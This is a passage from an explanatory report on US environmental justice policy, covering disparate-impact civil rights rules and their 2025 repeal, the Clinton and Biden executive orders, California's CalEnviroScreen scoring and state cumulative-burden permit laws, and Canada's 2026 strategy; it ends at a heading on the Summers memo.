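After *Sandoval*, people could use the effects rules only by complaining to the federal agency that funded the recipient. EPA could investigate, negotiate an agreement and, as a last resort, withdraw funding, but it rarely went that far. In its first decision on the merits, in 1998, it rejected a complaint about a proposed steel mill near Flint, Michigan. It reasoned that a mill meeting air quality standards would cause no harm, so it did not need to consider how harm was distributed. Orlofsky rejected this reasoning three years later.

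Complainants also waited a long time. A 2011 Deloitte review found that EPA met its own 20-day deadline for deciding whether to accept a complaint in only 6 per cent of 247 cases. That year EPA made its first preliminary finding of disparate impact, on a 1999 complaint about the pesticide methyl bromide near California schools with mostly Latino pupils. It settled with the state without including the families who had complained. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2015 that EPA had rejected or dismissed more than nine in ten complaints. EPA made its first formal finding of discrimination in January 2017, on a 1992 complaint about a Michigan power station. The finding concerned how the state had treated Black residents at hearings, not the pollution.

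Part of the explanation is that EPA relies on state agencies to run its programmes, and taking away a state's grants would weaken protection for everyone there, including the people who complained. States knew this, so the threat was weak. But complaints could still bring a state to negotiate, as the Kettleman City complaint did before the 2016 settlement. EPA's record is more a sign of poor enforcement than of a fault in the impact test.

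### The Louisiana investigation

EPA's most ambitious attempt concerned "Cancer Alley", the stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans lined with refineries and chemical plants. In 2022 it accepted complaints about two state agencies. One complaint concerned a plant in St. John the Baptist Parish that emitted chloroprene, which EPA considers a likely cause of cancer, near a primary school, and another concerned a large plastics complex planned in St. James Parish. That October EPA sent the state a letter with initial findings suggesting that Black residents bore a disproportionate cancer risk and that the state's permitting may have contributed to it.

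Louisiana sued in May 2023 to stop investigations of this kind. EPA closed the St. John the Baptist case the next month, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla (2024), and also closed the St. James case. It made no final finding on whether Louisiana's agencies broke the rules. *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* (Bogardus, 2026) attributes the closure to pressure from Republican officials inside and outside the state.

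The state continued its lawsuit even after the investigation had ended. In January 2024 Judge James Cain barred EPA and the Justice Department from enforcing the effects rules against Louisiana. EPA (2025) summarises his reasons. When Congress attaches conditions to federal money, it must state them unambiguously, and Title VI does not mention effects. Cain also applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great importance. In his view, a 1983 case in which a majority of Supreme Court justices had accepted effects rules did not settle the matter, because those justices had not asked whether the condition was clear.

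Cain made the ban permanent that August and widened it from state agencies to every entity in Louisiana. He wrote that the rules were "illegal anywhere in the United States", but Bloomberg Law's *Judge Quashes EPA Civil Rights Regulations for Louisiana* (2024) notes that the order applied only in that state. *Louisiana Federal Court Permanently Stops Title VI Protections Statewide*, by the campaigning law firm Earthjustice, says the ban also covers basic services such as sewage and drinking water.

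Louisiana then asked Cain to strike down the rules nationwide. It argued in part that Michigan had agreed to study the combined effects of pollution, which could disadvantage Louisiana in competing for grants. In September 2026, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (Dickerson, 2026) reported a ruling that permanently barred enforcement against Louisiana entities, as had been the case since 2024. If the judge also vacated the rules, as the title indicates, they may no longer have force in any state.

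### The federal government withdraws

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order revoked the 1966 and 1973 presidential approvals of the Justice Department's effects rules. It also directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing any such rules, so enforcement could stop before the rules were amended. It directed the attorney general to look for state laws with an impact test that federal law might override.

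The Department of Justice (2025) published its final rule on 10 December, effective the same day. The rule deletes the general ban on methods with a discriminatory effect and removes the words "or effect" from the clause on choosing sites, which now covers only a discriminatory purpose. The clause applies to recipients of Justice Department money, such as police forces and prisons, and not to landfills. But the department approves other agencies' Title VI rules, so its wording is the model for them.

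The department did not ask for public comment, relying on an exception for rules about grants and contracts. Opponents who sue would probably challenge this first, since a rule that changes the civil rights duties of thousands of recipients is more than a detail of grant administration. The department could reply that Title VI only sets conditions on grants.

Commerce, Interior and Agriculture have since rescinded their effects rules, according to the Harvard program. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported that Transportation did the same in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that Education followed in July. The Health Department issued its own final rule the same year, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)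 discusses what it could mean for racial disparities in health. On 11 August 2026 EPA sent a similar rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, Bogardus reports.

People who want to challenge a permit on racial grounds can still sue over intentional discrimination. The 1994 executive order on environmental justice did not give them a right to sue. States may have their own laws, as New Jersey does for permits.

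### The case for each test

The Justice Department first argues from the text of the law. Title VI bans discrimination "on the ground of" race, the Supreme Court has said that this means intentional discrimination, and a statute has only one best meaning. An agency that may "effectuate" that ban therefore cannot ban something much broader. The department adds that Congress has had ample opportunity to write an impact test into Title VI but has not done so. Defenders of the rules can answer that Congress also left them alone for sixty years. The department has the stronger textual argument, because the words Congress passed are better evidence of what it wanted than its failure to repeal a regulation. But this argument is about who should have adopted the impact test, and Congress could still adopt it.

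The second argument is constitutional. A recipient can be liable for a disparity that it did not intend and may not know about. The department argues that, to protect itself, the recipient must study outcomes by race and then adjust them, which means treating people differently by race. Louisiana made a version of this argument about pollution. ABC News' *The EPA can't use Civil Rights Act to fight environmental injustice* reports that the state called the policy discriminatory because it would regulate pollutants according to the race of the people affected.

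This objection has more force for jobs and university places than for siting. An employer who wants to change the racial balance of its staff may turn someone down because of race, and the executive order's practical examples are about hiring. A state that finds that its permits burden a Black neighbourhood can require better filters, move a truck route or build a smaller plant without refusing anyone anything because of race. But moving a landfill to another town because the people there were white would be intentional discrimination, which the intent test would rightly prohibit.

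Critics of the intent test object that it lets foreseeable harm continue as long as officials have some other reason for each decision. The Harvard program cites neutral, well-meant policies whose effects go back to earlier discrimination. Officials who follow an old zoning map, for instance, leave no minutes or letters that show prejudice. King and Queen County could have built a fifth and a sixth landfill beside Black residents on the same reasoning. Judge Cain's statement that "pollution does not discriminate", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Legal Crusade Over Cancer Alley Imperils Environmental Justice* (2024), is true of the chemicals but leaves out the people who decide where a plant may operate.

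The Justice Department considered the argument that data on effects can expose hidden prejudice or indifference. It replied that courts may still use such data as evidence of intent, and that the costs of the impact test outweigh its benefits. This answers the concern about hidden prejudice but not the one about indifference, which is lawful under *Feeney*. The department also gave little evidence of the costs. It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of its own recipients from 2020 to 2024, did not know how many rested only on effects, and described its enforcement of the effects rules since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". Rules that it hardly enforced seem unlikely to have been such a heavy burden, though recipients may have spent money on avoiding complaints.

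The department treats the need to investigate racial effects as a burden, but for people who live near proposed sites, that investigation is much of the benefit of a disparate-impact standard. An intent test gives officials a reason not to investigate, since an agency that never studies who lives near its sites leaves little evidence of discriminatory intent. The study is usually cheap because census figures for any proposed site are already public.

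## US federal environmental justice policy and its repeal

The civil rights rules applied to states and others that took federal money. Presidents directed the federal agencies themselves through executive orders, which are written instructions that need no vote in Congress. Bill Clinton signed the first on environmental justice in 1994, and Joe Biden added two more. Donald Trump revoked all three within two days of returning to office in January 2025.

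### Clinton's order

Executive Order 12898, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Actions To Address Environmental Justice in Minority Populations and Low-Income Populations* (1994), required each agency to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse human health or environmental effects" that its work had on minority and low-income people. Agencies had a year to write a strategy and two years to report progress to a working group of 17 departments and offices. They also had to collect data on the race and income of people living around facilities that became the subject of major federal environmental action.

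Much of the order was optional. Agencies had to act only as far as was "practicable and permitted by law". The order allowed them to translate important documents for people with limited English but would not have required anyone to do so for a town like Kettleman City.

The central standard requires that an effect be harmful and that it fall more heavily on the minority or low-income group than on other people. For example, the mercury in a river might be at a level that is safe for people who eat its fish once a month but harmful to members of a nearby tribe who eat it five times a week. The order told agencies to study people who live on the fish and game they catch, whom agencies would miss if they only mapped how far people live from a factory.

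The order did not specify how much heavier the effect had to be, or which people to compare. In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, advised agencies to look for areas where minorities were more than half the population or a "meaningfully greater" share than in the wider area. Agencies still chose the wider area themselves, and the same freedom to choose boundaries had produced conflicting results in the siting research.

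### Environmental reviews and lawsuits

The order had the most influence through the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In a memorandum issued with the order, Clinton told agencies to include effects on minority and low-income communities in these studies. An agency reviewing a highway, for example, would consider who lived along the route as well as how much noise traffic would make.

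Residents could not sue an agency for ignoring the order. Its last section describes it as a measure to improve the government's internal management and rules out any right to judicial review. A president can instruct officials, but generally only Congress can give citizens a new right to sue them.

In 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that if an agency chose to include an environmental justice analysis in its environmental review, judges could check whether the analysis was reasonable, as they could with any other part of the review. In 2021 the same court applied this to two gas export terminals planned near Brownsville, Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had looked for affected communities only within two miles of the sites, although it had found that the terminals could affect air quality up to 31 miles away. The court told the commission to justify the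 two-mile limit or use a different one. The commission studied a larger area and approved the terminals again in 2023. Residents could use the courts to make an agency study the burden on them properly, but not to make it reduce that burden.

### What the order changed

Evaluations of the order were mostly critical. In 2003 the US Commission on Civil Rights concluded that four agencies, including EPA, had not fully carried it out. EPA's inspector general reported in 2004 that the agency had still not defined which communities the order covered. GAO found in 2019 that most of the 16 agencies then in the working group had written strategies, but only six had updated them in recent years, and most had no way to assess their progress. The political scientist David Konisky compared states' enforcement of pollution laws before and after 1994 and found that the order had little effect on enforcement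 in poor and minority areas.

Most of these evaluations examined whether agencies had followed procedures, so they cannot show whether pollution would have been more unequal without the order. The order did produce data, make environmental justice part of project reviews, and give agencies staff whose job was to raise it. But there is no good evidence that it changed where facilities were sited.

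### Justice40

Biden's Executive Order 14008, signed on 27 January 2021, was mainly about climate change, but it also set a goal, known as Justice40, that 40 per cent of the overall benefits of certain federal spending should go to disadvantaged communities. The spending covered clean energy, public transport, housing, job training, water systems and pollution clean-up. By late 2023 the White House counted 518 covered programmes in 19 agencies, many of them much older than the initiative. Justice40 therefore mostly directed money that Congress had already approved and was not a new fund.

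The government defined disadvantaged places without using race. In general, a census tract qualified if it ranked high for both low income and at least one burden, such as pollution or flood risk. Land belonging to federally recognised tribes also qualified. Officials left out race partly because they expected courts to strike down a formula that included it. Some campaigners objected that a formula without race would miss minority neighbourhoods that were polluted but not poor enough to qualify.

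The 40 per cent goal applied to benefits, not dollars, which made the results hard to measure. Suppose a city spends $50 million of federal money on electric buses and keeps them at a depot in a disadvantaged tract. If 30 per cent of the passengers live in disadvantaged tracts, $15 million might count as benefits to those tracts. If the main benefit is cleaner air around the depot, nearly all $50 million might count. Agencies worked out their own methods, so their percentages could not simply be added together.

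The goal applied to programmes with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend, but that figure doesn't measure how much reached poor places. Clean-up and construction take years, so many projects had barely begun when Trump ended the initiative, and nobody could say whether it had met its target.

### The 2023 order and the 2022 grants

Executive Order 14096, which Biden signed on 21 April 2023, added to Clinton's 1994 order without replacing it. As Gravel2Gavel, a law-firm blog, pointed out, the new order defined environmental justice, which the 1994 order had not. The definition covered climate change and people with disabilities. The new order also dropped the word "high" from the standard, leaving "disproportionate and adverse". The White House said that the meaning was the same, but that "high" had led some officials to think that only large effects counted. The order directed agencies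 to consider environmental justice in their project reviews and created a White House office for it.

The grants had a firmer legal basis because Congress funded them by statute. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave EPA $3 billion for environmental and climate justice grants to community groups, or to tribes, local governments and universities working with them. EPA awarded most of the money by January 2025, for projects such as air monitoring, safer drinking water and flood protection.

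### The January 2025 orders

Four executive orders ended the federal environmental justice policy. Two of them, issued on the same day, revoked the same Biden orders. Some accounts give the wrong date for when Clinton's order was revoked.

| Order | Signed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 14148 | 20 January 2025 | Revoked 14008, including Justice40, and 14096 |
| 14154 | 20 January 2025 | Revoked both again, abolished offices they had created and paused spending under the Inflation Reduction Act |
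| 14151 | 20 January 2025 | Told agencies to end environmental justice offices and jobs within 60 days |
| 14173 | 21 January 2025 | Revoked 12898 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders* also attributes the end of Clinton's order to 14173.

The administration gave different reasons in different orders. The Federal Register's *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14173, presents the revocation as part of a campaign against illegal preferences by race and sex. It claims that such preferences put people's safety at risk in medicine, aviation and policing. It does not discuss pollution, and the words "environmental justice" appear only in the title of the order it revokes. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025)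 adds the economic argument that "climate extremism" had raised inflation and overburdened businesses. The Federal Register's *Unleashing American Energy* (2025) directs agencies to consider only the environmental matters that legislation requires when they decide on permits.

Critics answered that the old policy protected people's health. Peggy Shepard, who runs the New York group WE ACT for Environmental Justice, told E&E News that the change was "turning the clock back on decades of work" (*Trump scraps Clinton EJ order, calling it ‘discrimination’*).

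The charge of racial preference is weak. Clinton's order mentioned minority populations, but it told agencies to look for unequal harm, not to favour anyone for a job or a contract, and it also covered poor white towns. Justice40's formula did not use race. The argument about cost and delay is stronger, because reviews take time and thirty years of evaluations had found little evidence that they helped. But the evaluators blamed agencies for failing to carry out the order and measure results, and that failure is as good a reason to enforce the order as to repeal it.

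### Offices, grants and courts

The EPA put about 170 environmental justice staff on leave in February 2025. In March its administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that it would close the environmental justice offices at its headquarters and in all ten regions. In April the agency disclosed in a court filing that it was cancelling 781 grants, including its environmental justice grants. Zeldin argued that the money had gone to left-wing activists rather than to cleaning up pollution.

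One of the cancelled grants was $20 million to protect the riverbank of the Native Village of Kipnuk, Alaska, from erosion. In October 2025 the remains of a typhoon flooded the village and forced its people to leave. The work could not have been finished in time to stop that flood, so the cancellation did not cause the damage. But Zeldin's description does not fit this grant, which was for construction in a place clearly in danger.

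Recipients who sued had mixed results. In June 2025 Judge Adam Abelson in Maryland ruled that EPA had unlawfully cancelled grants to three organisations that were to distribute money to small local groups. He reasoned that Congress had told EPA to fund environmental justice work, so EPA could not end the grants merely because it no longer supported that aim. The next month Congress repealed the section of the act that had created the grants and took back the money that EPA had not yet committed.

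In August Judge Richard Leon in Washington dismissed a class action brought on behalf of several hundred grant recipients. He held that their claims were essentially for breach of contract and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a programme, so a community could win there and still not get its project. The Supreme Court had already pointed lower courts in this direction in April, in an emergency order about teacher-training grants. The recipients appealed.

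### Canada's strategy

Canada moved the other way by statute. Justice Canada's *National Strategy Respecting Environmental Racism and Environmental Justice Act* (2024) requires the environment minister to study the link between race, socio-economic status and environmental risk, and to set out measures in response, which may include compensation and changes to federal law. The minister must also report to Parliament every five years on whether the strategy is working.

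The strategy was due by 20 June 2026. In *Carney administration breaks legal deadline on environmental justice while fast-tracking oil*, Elizabeth May, the Green Party leader who sponsored the bill, criticised the government for missing that date. The government published a draft six days late and the final version, Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Canada's National Strategy Respecting Environmental Racism and Environmental Justice 2026-2031* (2026), on 23 October.

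The draft's study found that some groups were more likely than others to live near certain hazards, but the pattern changed with the method and the size of the areas compared. The method mattered because officials calculated potential hazard by multiplying the number of hazardous sites in an area by its population in hundreds, then dividing by its land area in square kilometres. A city district with three sites and 5,000 people on 10 square kilometres scores 15. A rural area with three sites and 500 people on 1,000 square kilometres scores 0.015, even if all 500 live in one village beside the sites. A remote First Nation could therefore look a thousand times safer than a city district even if its people live just as close to the hazard. The department acknowledged that the measure assumes people and hazards are spread evenly, and warned against using its maps alone to decide which communities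 suffer environmental racism.

*Canada’s draft National Strategy Respecting Environmental Racism and Environmental Justice 2026-2031*, from Environment and Climate Change Canada, proposed modest actions, including a dedicated federal team, guidance on consulting communities, and a shared method for measuring burdens. Groups that had campaigned for the act wanted binding commitments, each with a responsible department and a timetable. The final version is softer in at least one place. Its conditions for environmental justice include "community informed decision-making", where the draft had "equitable decision-making".

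### How long an executive order lasts

Clinton's order lasted almost 31 years, through four later presidencies, including Trump's first. Order 14008 lasted a week less than four years, and 14096 lasted 21 months. Clinton's order probably survived longest because it required the least of agencies, cost little, and gave few opponents a reason to attack it. Once Biden tied the same idea to large sums of money, opponents had more reason to repeal it. In the National Law Review's *With Executive Orders, President Trump Reshapes Federal Environmental and Energy Policy*, lawyers compare policies made by executive order to the straw houses in "The Three Little Pigs".

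Legislation does not always last much longer. Congress repealed the 2022 grant programme after less than three years. But repeal took a vote of both houses, and recipients who had signed agreements could at least go to court. Canada's government missed its deadline without penalty because the act sets none, but later governments must keep reporting on the strategy unless Parliament changes the law.

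A future president could restore Clinton's order in a day, and a later president could revoke it as quickly. For the duty it placed on federal agencies to last, Congress would have to write it into a statute and let residents sue when agencies ignore it.

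## Measuring and limiting cumulative burdens

Cumulative burden is the combined load of all pollution sources on one community, together with whatever makes its people more vulnerable. Clinton's order gave residents no way to make federal agencies reduce that load. A few states now require officials to consider cumulative burden before they approve another facility, and New Jersey sometimes requires them to refuse.

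### Why lawful permits can add up to harm

Permit officers usually judge one facility at a time. Suppose a state refuses any plant that would raise its neighbours' lifetime cancer risk by more than ten in a million. Over twenty years, eight plants open around one neighbourhood, and each adds eight in a million. Every permit is lawful, but the neighbours now face an added risk of 64 in a million, more than six times the limit for a single plant.

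Regulators limit the total amount of a few common pollutants in outdoor air, such as ozone and fine particles, but they set each limit separately. A neighbourhood could be just under every air limit and also have solvents in its wells and lead paint in its houses. August, Bangia and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* that standard risk assessments often cover a single pollutant or source, in air or in water but not both. They also cite a study of older women in which the link between fine particles and heart disease was 50 per cent stronger in poorer neighbourhoods, so the same air can do more damage in one place than in another.

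NRDC's *Community Wins Fight for the Illinois Environmental Justice Act* describes pollution building up in Black and Latino communities "one permit at a time". New Jersey approved the slag-grinding plant in Camden in this way.

### From pollution to a score

Officials need a way to compare places in order to act on cumulative burden. The best-known method is CalEnviroScreen, which California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) first released in 2013. The newest version, 5.0, came out on 1 July 2026 and scores each of the state's roughly 9,100 census tracts using 23 indicators in four groups. August and colleagues work through the calculation for a tract in Parlier, a town south-east of Fresno.

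| Group | Indicators | Parlier's average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone, fine particles, lead risk from housing, diesel, drinking water, pesticides, toxic releases, traffic | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects | Clean-up sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, polluted waters, small sources of toxic air pollution, solid waste | 40.96 |
| Sensitive populations | Asthma, heart attacks, diabetes, low birth weight | 88.54 |
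| Socio-economic factors | Education, housing costs, limited English, poverty, unemployment | 81.27 |

The agency first turns each indicator into a percentile, which is the percentage of tracts with a lower value. A tract with none of a given hazard scores zero for it. Parlier is at the 99.85th percentile for contaminated drinking water and the 95th for pesticides, but only the 15th for traffic. The agency then averages the percentiles within each group.

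The pollution burden combines the two pollution groups. Environmental effects count half as much as exposures because people can live near a contaminated site without coming into contact with the contamination. Parlier's pollution burden is (64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70. The other two groups count equally, so Parlier's score for population characteristics is (88.54 + 81.27) ÷ 2 = 84.91.

The agency divides each result by the highest in the state (82.39 for pollution and 96.71 for population) and multiplies by ten, which gives 6.88 and 8.78. It then multiplies the two together to get Parlier's score of 60.41 out of a possible 100, which puts it in the top 5 per cent of tracts.

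The agency multiplies the two scores because studies suggest that poverty and illness amplify the effects of pollution. In practice, a tract needs to score fairly high on both to rank near the top. Race is not one of the indicators.

Changing that one step can reverse the order of two tracts. *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2023) compares a tract that scores 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population with one that scores 6.5 and 6.1. Multiplying the scores gives 39.56 and 39.65, so the second tract ranks higher, and in version 4.0 it was the only one of the two in the top quarter. Averaging them gives 6.75 and 6.30, so the first tract ranks higher. Choosing between the methods requires a judgment, which no outside measurement can settle, about whether extreme pollution should count for less when the people living with it are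 relatively healthy and well off.

### How far the ranking depends on the method

The ranking matters because California's environmental agency, CalEPA, designates the top quarter of tracts as "disadvantaged communities". The state sells permits to emit greenhouse gases, and the law reserves at least 35 per cent of the money for these places and for low-income households. About 76 per cent of roughly $12 billion has gone to them, according to an official cited in Inside Climate News' *State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods*.

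Huynh and colleagues estimated the effect of designation on funding by comparing tracts just above and just below the cutoff, which should otherwise be similar. Designation increased a tract's funding by 104 per cent, with a range of uncertainty from 62 to 145 per cent. Over four years, the increase came to about $2.08 billion across 2,007 tracts. The evidence is strongest for tracts near the cutoff, and the total assumes that funding rose by the same proportion in tracts far above it.

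They also reproduced version 4.0 exactly and then varied three of its choices. Averaging the two scores instead of multiplying them changed the designation of 1.4 per cent of all tracts. Adding health measures such as cancer and kidney disease changed 4.3 per cent. Replacing percentiles with a scale that measures how far each tract is from the average changed about 5.4 per cent. In total, 16.1 per cent of tracts gained or lost designation under at least one combination of choices.

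The percentiles matter most because they discard the size of the differences between places. On a typical indicator, values differed more than four times as much between the 80th and 99th percentiles as between the 60th and 80th, but the two gaps are almost equal in percentile points. August and colleagues argue that keeping the size of the differences requires more confidence in the data than they have, and that the tool should find places with high values on many indicators, not just places with a few extreme values. Their argument is reasonable, but using percentiles works against a community with one terrible hazard.

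The 16.1 per cent figure counts every tract whose designation changed under at least one of seven alternatives, and no single alternative changed more than 9.8 per cent. Most of the instability is near the cutoff. A tract at the 75th percentile could move across 44 percentile ranks, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th. Parlier would therefore probably qualify under most reasonable methods. One tract in San Francisco's Chinatown, which missed the 2026 cutoff with a percentile of 74.5, might well qualify under a different method.

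Each change also favours some groups over others. Adding more diseases would take designation away from tracts with large Black populations, because low birth weight would then count for less, and it is especially common among Black infants. Measuring lung disease by survey instead of by emergency visits for asthma would favour tracts with many immigrants, who use emergency rooms less. Huynh and colleagues showed that someone who chose the methods and weights for political ends could raise the number of designated tracts in one party's districts by up to 39 per cent. They did not find that anyone had done so, and they could run the test only because OEHHA publishes its data and formulas.

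### The Hunters Point shipyard

The most disputed result in version 5.0 is the score for the San Francisco tract that contains the Hunters Point Naval Shipyard, a Superfund site with radioactive contamination. According to comments from the City and County of San Francisco (2026), the tract was at the 83rd percentile in version 4.0 and the 43rd in the draft of version 5.0. Local groups objected, and the agency found that it had left out some diesel emissions across the state and had the wrong address for a large producer of hazardous waste in the tract. It corrected both mistakes, but the tract's final rank was the 42nd percentile.

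*Public Comment on the Preliminary 2026 SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026), by the Bayview Hunters Point/Southeast San Francisco AB 617 Community Steering Committee, explains much of the low rank. The tract is at the 98.66th percentile for clean-up sites, but only the 2nd for small sources of toxic air pollution. The committee suggests the second figure is low because much of the land is closed, which leaves few businesses to cause new pollution. After averaging, the tract's pollution burden is at the 35th percentile.

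The tract's population also doubled between the two versions. OEHHA says in its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) that wealthier people probably moved into new housing there, and acknowledges that this does not mean conditions improved for longer-term residents. The influx is the opposite of the change Been described around Houston's landfills, and it makes the poorer residents harder to see in the data.

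The tract kept its designation only because CalEPA carries over places that qualified in 2022. The 2026 list has 2,259 tracts that qualified by score, nine that qualified by pollution alone and 436 carried over, as well as tribal lands, according to OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities*. Huynh and colleagues estimated that accepting designations from two versions of the tool cuts the instability by about 41 per cent, and that adding a third model of their own would cut it by 71 per cent. CalEPA declined to go back further than one version, because older data are out of date and a longer list would spread the money over more places. The committee's proposal, which would cost little, was to keep the shipyard on the list for as long as it remains a Superfund site with restricted access.

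### The federal tools

Until 2025 the federal government ran two main screening tools. One of them, the EPA's EJScreen, gave each area a percentile for each hazard, and an index that combined that hazard with the residents' income and race. It could show that a neighbourhood had unusually high diesel pollution, but it did not combine diesel with other hazards, such as lead paint, into an overall score.

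The White House's Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, which officials used for Justice40, classified each census tract as disadvantaged or not. In general, a tract qualified as disadvantaged if it was at or above the 90th percentile nationally for at least one burden and the 65th for low income. This test was easy to explain, but it did not measure cumulative burden. A low-income tract at the 89th percentile for every burden did not qualify, even though one at the 90th for a single burden did.

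The formula was also a poor guide to reducing racial gaps in pollution. *Encoding Justice with Data* (Daouda and Gould 2026) describes a simulation in which cutting emissions in the qualifying tracts sometimes widened racial differences in exposure to fine particles. This is not very surprising, because the formula did not use race and its designers did not intend it to close those gaps.

The Trump administration took both tools offline in early 2025. A coalition restored them, in some cases within days, according to Public Environmental Data Partners' *Reimagining A New Future For Environmental Justice Tools* (2026). In 2026 the coalition interviewed about 20 users and held four workshops on redesigning the tools. Residents can still look up their neighbourhoods, but no federal agency has to take the results into account. The maps will also become less accurate if the government stops collecting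 the data behind them.

### New Jersey's law

New Jersey was the first state to require officials to refuse some permits because of cumulative burden. The governor signed the law in September 2020, and the detailed rules took effect on 17 April 2023.

The law covers eight kinds of facility, including major sources of air pollution, incinerators, large sewage works, waste transfer stations, scrapyards and landfills. It does not cover warehouses, even those that attract thousands of diesel trucks. The facility must also be in an "overburdened community", which is a census block group (a unit smaller than a tract) where at least 35 per cent of households have low incomes, at least 40 per cent of residents are minorities or members of a state-recognised tribe, or at least 40 per cent of households have limited English. Unlike California, New Jersey uses only these facts about residents to decide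 where the law applies, and measures pollution afterwards.

The applicant writes a report on the facility's effects and holds a public hearing in the community. The report covers 26 stressors, such as ozone, contaminated sites and unemployment. For each one, the state checks whether the community is worse off than the typical non-overburdened block group in the county or the state, whichever comparison is stricter. It then counts the stressors on which the community is worse off and compares that total with the typical total elsewhere. For example, if a community is worse off on 18 stressors and the typical total is 13, it already bears a disproportionate burden.

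The state must refuse a permit for a new facility that would unavoidably add to such a burden, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community. Under the rules, it must meet an essential environmental, health or safety need of the people living there and have no reasonable alternative. A pumping station that keeps sewage out of the neighbourhood's streets might qualify, but an incinerator for the whole region's garbage probably would not. When an existing facility wants to expand or to renew a major air pollution permit, the law allows the state to impose conditions but not to refuse.

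This last limit matters because most of the pollution in these communities comes from existing facilities. Permit conditions can reduce it, but slowly, as each permit comes up for renewal.

Two industry groups, one representing scrap recyclers and the other a joint body of employers and a construction union, challenged the rules in court in June 2023, according to the law firm Archer. On 5 January 2026 a state appeals court unanimously upheld the rules. *New Jersey Appellate Division Affirms NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, by Yira, Goodwin and Clarke, reports that the court rejected arguments that the department had exceeded its authority and that the rules were vague and arbitrary. Earthjustice's *Victory* adds that the court agreed that companies cannot use economic benefits to justify new pollution in these communities.

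### New York, Minnesota and Illinois

New York's law has been in force since the end of 2024. Officials may not approve a new project that would add more than a trivial amount to a disproportionate pollution burden in a disadvantaged community, or renew a permit if that would significantly increase the burden. The state's map designates 35 per cent of census tracts as disadvantaged. According to Daouda and Gould, New York adds its pollution and population scores instead of multiplying them, and it counts race and climate risk.

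Minnesota must analyse cumulative effects before it issues certain air permits in or near poor or minority areas. The approach began with a 2008 law that covered only part of Minneapolis, and in 2023 the state extended it to the rest of the Twin Cities region, Duluth and Rochester. If a facility would do substantial harm, the company must sign an agreement to provide benefits to the community before it can get a permit. These agreements resemble the compensation schemes for landfills and raise the same question of whether a poor community can bargain on equal terms.

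The Illinois legislature passed *Public Act 104-0827* on 30 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 7 August. The act uses a formula much like California's. The state averages percentiles for 13 environmental indicators, seven of them at half weight, and multiplies the result by the average for six facts about residents, which include poverty and age but not race. The law covers the top quarter of block groups and everything within a mile of them.

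From 1 January 2027, companies that want to build or expand a significant source of air pollution in these areas will face a closer review. Officials must notify people who have asked for notice, look for ways to cut emissions and consider the company's past violations. They can require better monitoring or limits on operation. But if they find that a permit would have disproportionate effects, the act requires them only to "consider" further measures, not to refuse the permit.

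Trinity Consultants' *Senate Bill 3772* notes that the bill mostly turns the agency's existing practices into law. Many of those practices come from a 2024 agreement with the EPA, which the act cites. The federal government has since given up most of the civil rights enforcement that produced such agreements, so writing the terms into state law protects them from further changes in federal policy.

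### Jobs, stigma and false precision

Critics of these laws argue that they will reduce jobs in poor neighbourhoods. This concern is serious where residents would choose the work, and New Jersey's rule does not let them choose to accept a new facility. But the law leaves existing plants open, covers only eight kinds of facility and lets companies build elsewhere in the state. A new plant's workers may also live somewhere else, while its neighbours cannot avoid the smoke. A better objection is that a company may keep running an old, dirty plant because it cannot get a permit for a cleaner one nearby. Officials can reduce this problem by treating a replacement as avoiding an added burden, as long as the old plant closes.

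An official label could also lower house prices or put off employers. In the San Francisco dispute, residents campaigned to keep the label, which suggests that they worry more about losing it. But the label brings money in California and mainly restrictions in New Jersey, so the Californian case is weak evidence about stigma in New Jersey.

The objection about precision is strongest when a grant depends on a single cutoff. *Utilization of the Maryland Environmental Justice Screening Tool* notes that EJScreen could not reliably rank places whose percentiles differed only slightly. A state could pay partial grants to places just below its cutoff, so that missing it by half a point would not mean getting nothing. Huynh and colleagues suggest tiered funding of this kind, or a lottery weighted by score.

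A more basic problem is that an index ranks places but does not estimate harm. If pollution halved or doubled in every tract in California, the percentiles would not change, and a quarter of the tracts would still count as disadvantaged. August and colleagues therefore warn against using CalEnviroScreen to predict the effects of a proposed project. The score also leaves out the number of people at risk, so a tract of 11,000 people can rank the same as one of 1,000. OEHHA considered counting population but decided that this would put rural areas at a disadvantage.

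An index is therefore a reasonable way to decide where to send clean-up money or inspectors, because those decisions are about which places to help first. A permit decision also needs an estimate of what the new facility will emit, who will breathe it and what it will do to people who are already exposed to other pollution. New Jersey requires companies to report on a facility's own contribution, but the state still judges a community's burden relative to other communities. A block group could pass if pollution is almost as high in the typical community of both its county and the state, even if the air in all of these places makes people ill.

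## The efficiency argument for polluting poor countries

A company can respond to a strict pollution rule by moving its polluting operations to a place with weaker rules. Environmental justice campaigners object that the harm then falls on people with less money and less power to resist. Some economists answer that such a move can leave both places better off, even when the pollution goes to a much poorer country. The best-known statement of this argument is a memo of 12 December 1991 issued under the name of Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank.

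### The Summers memo

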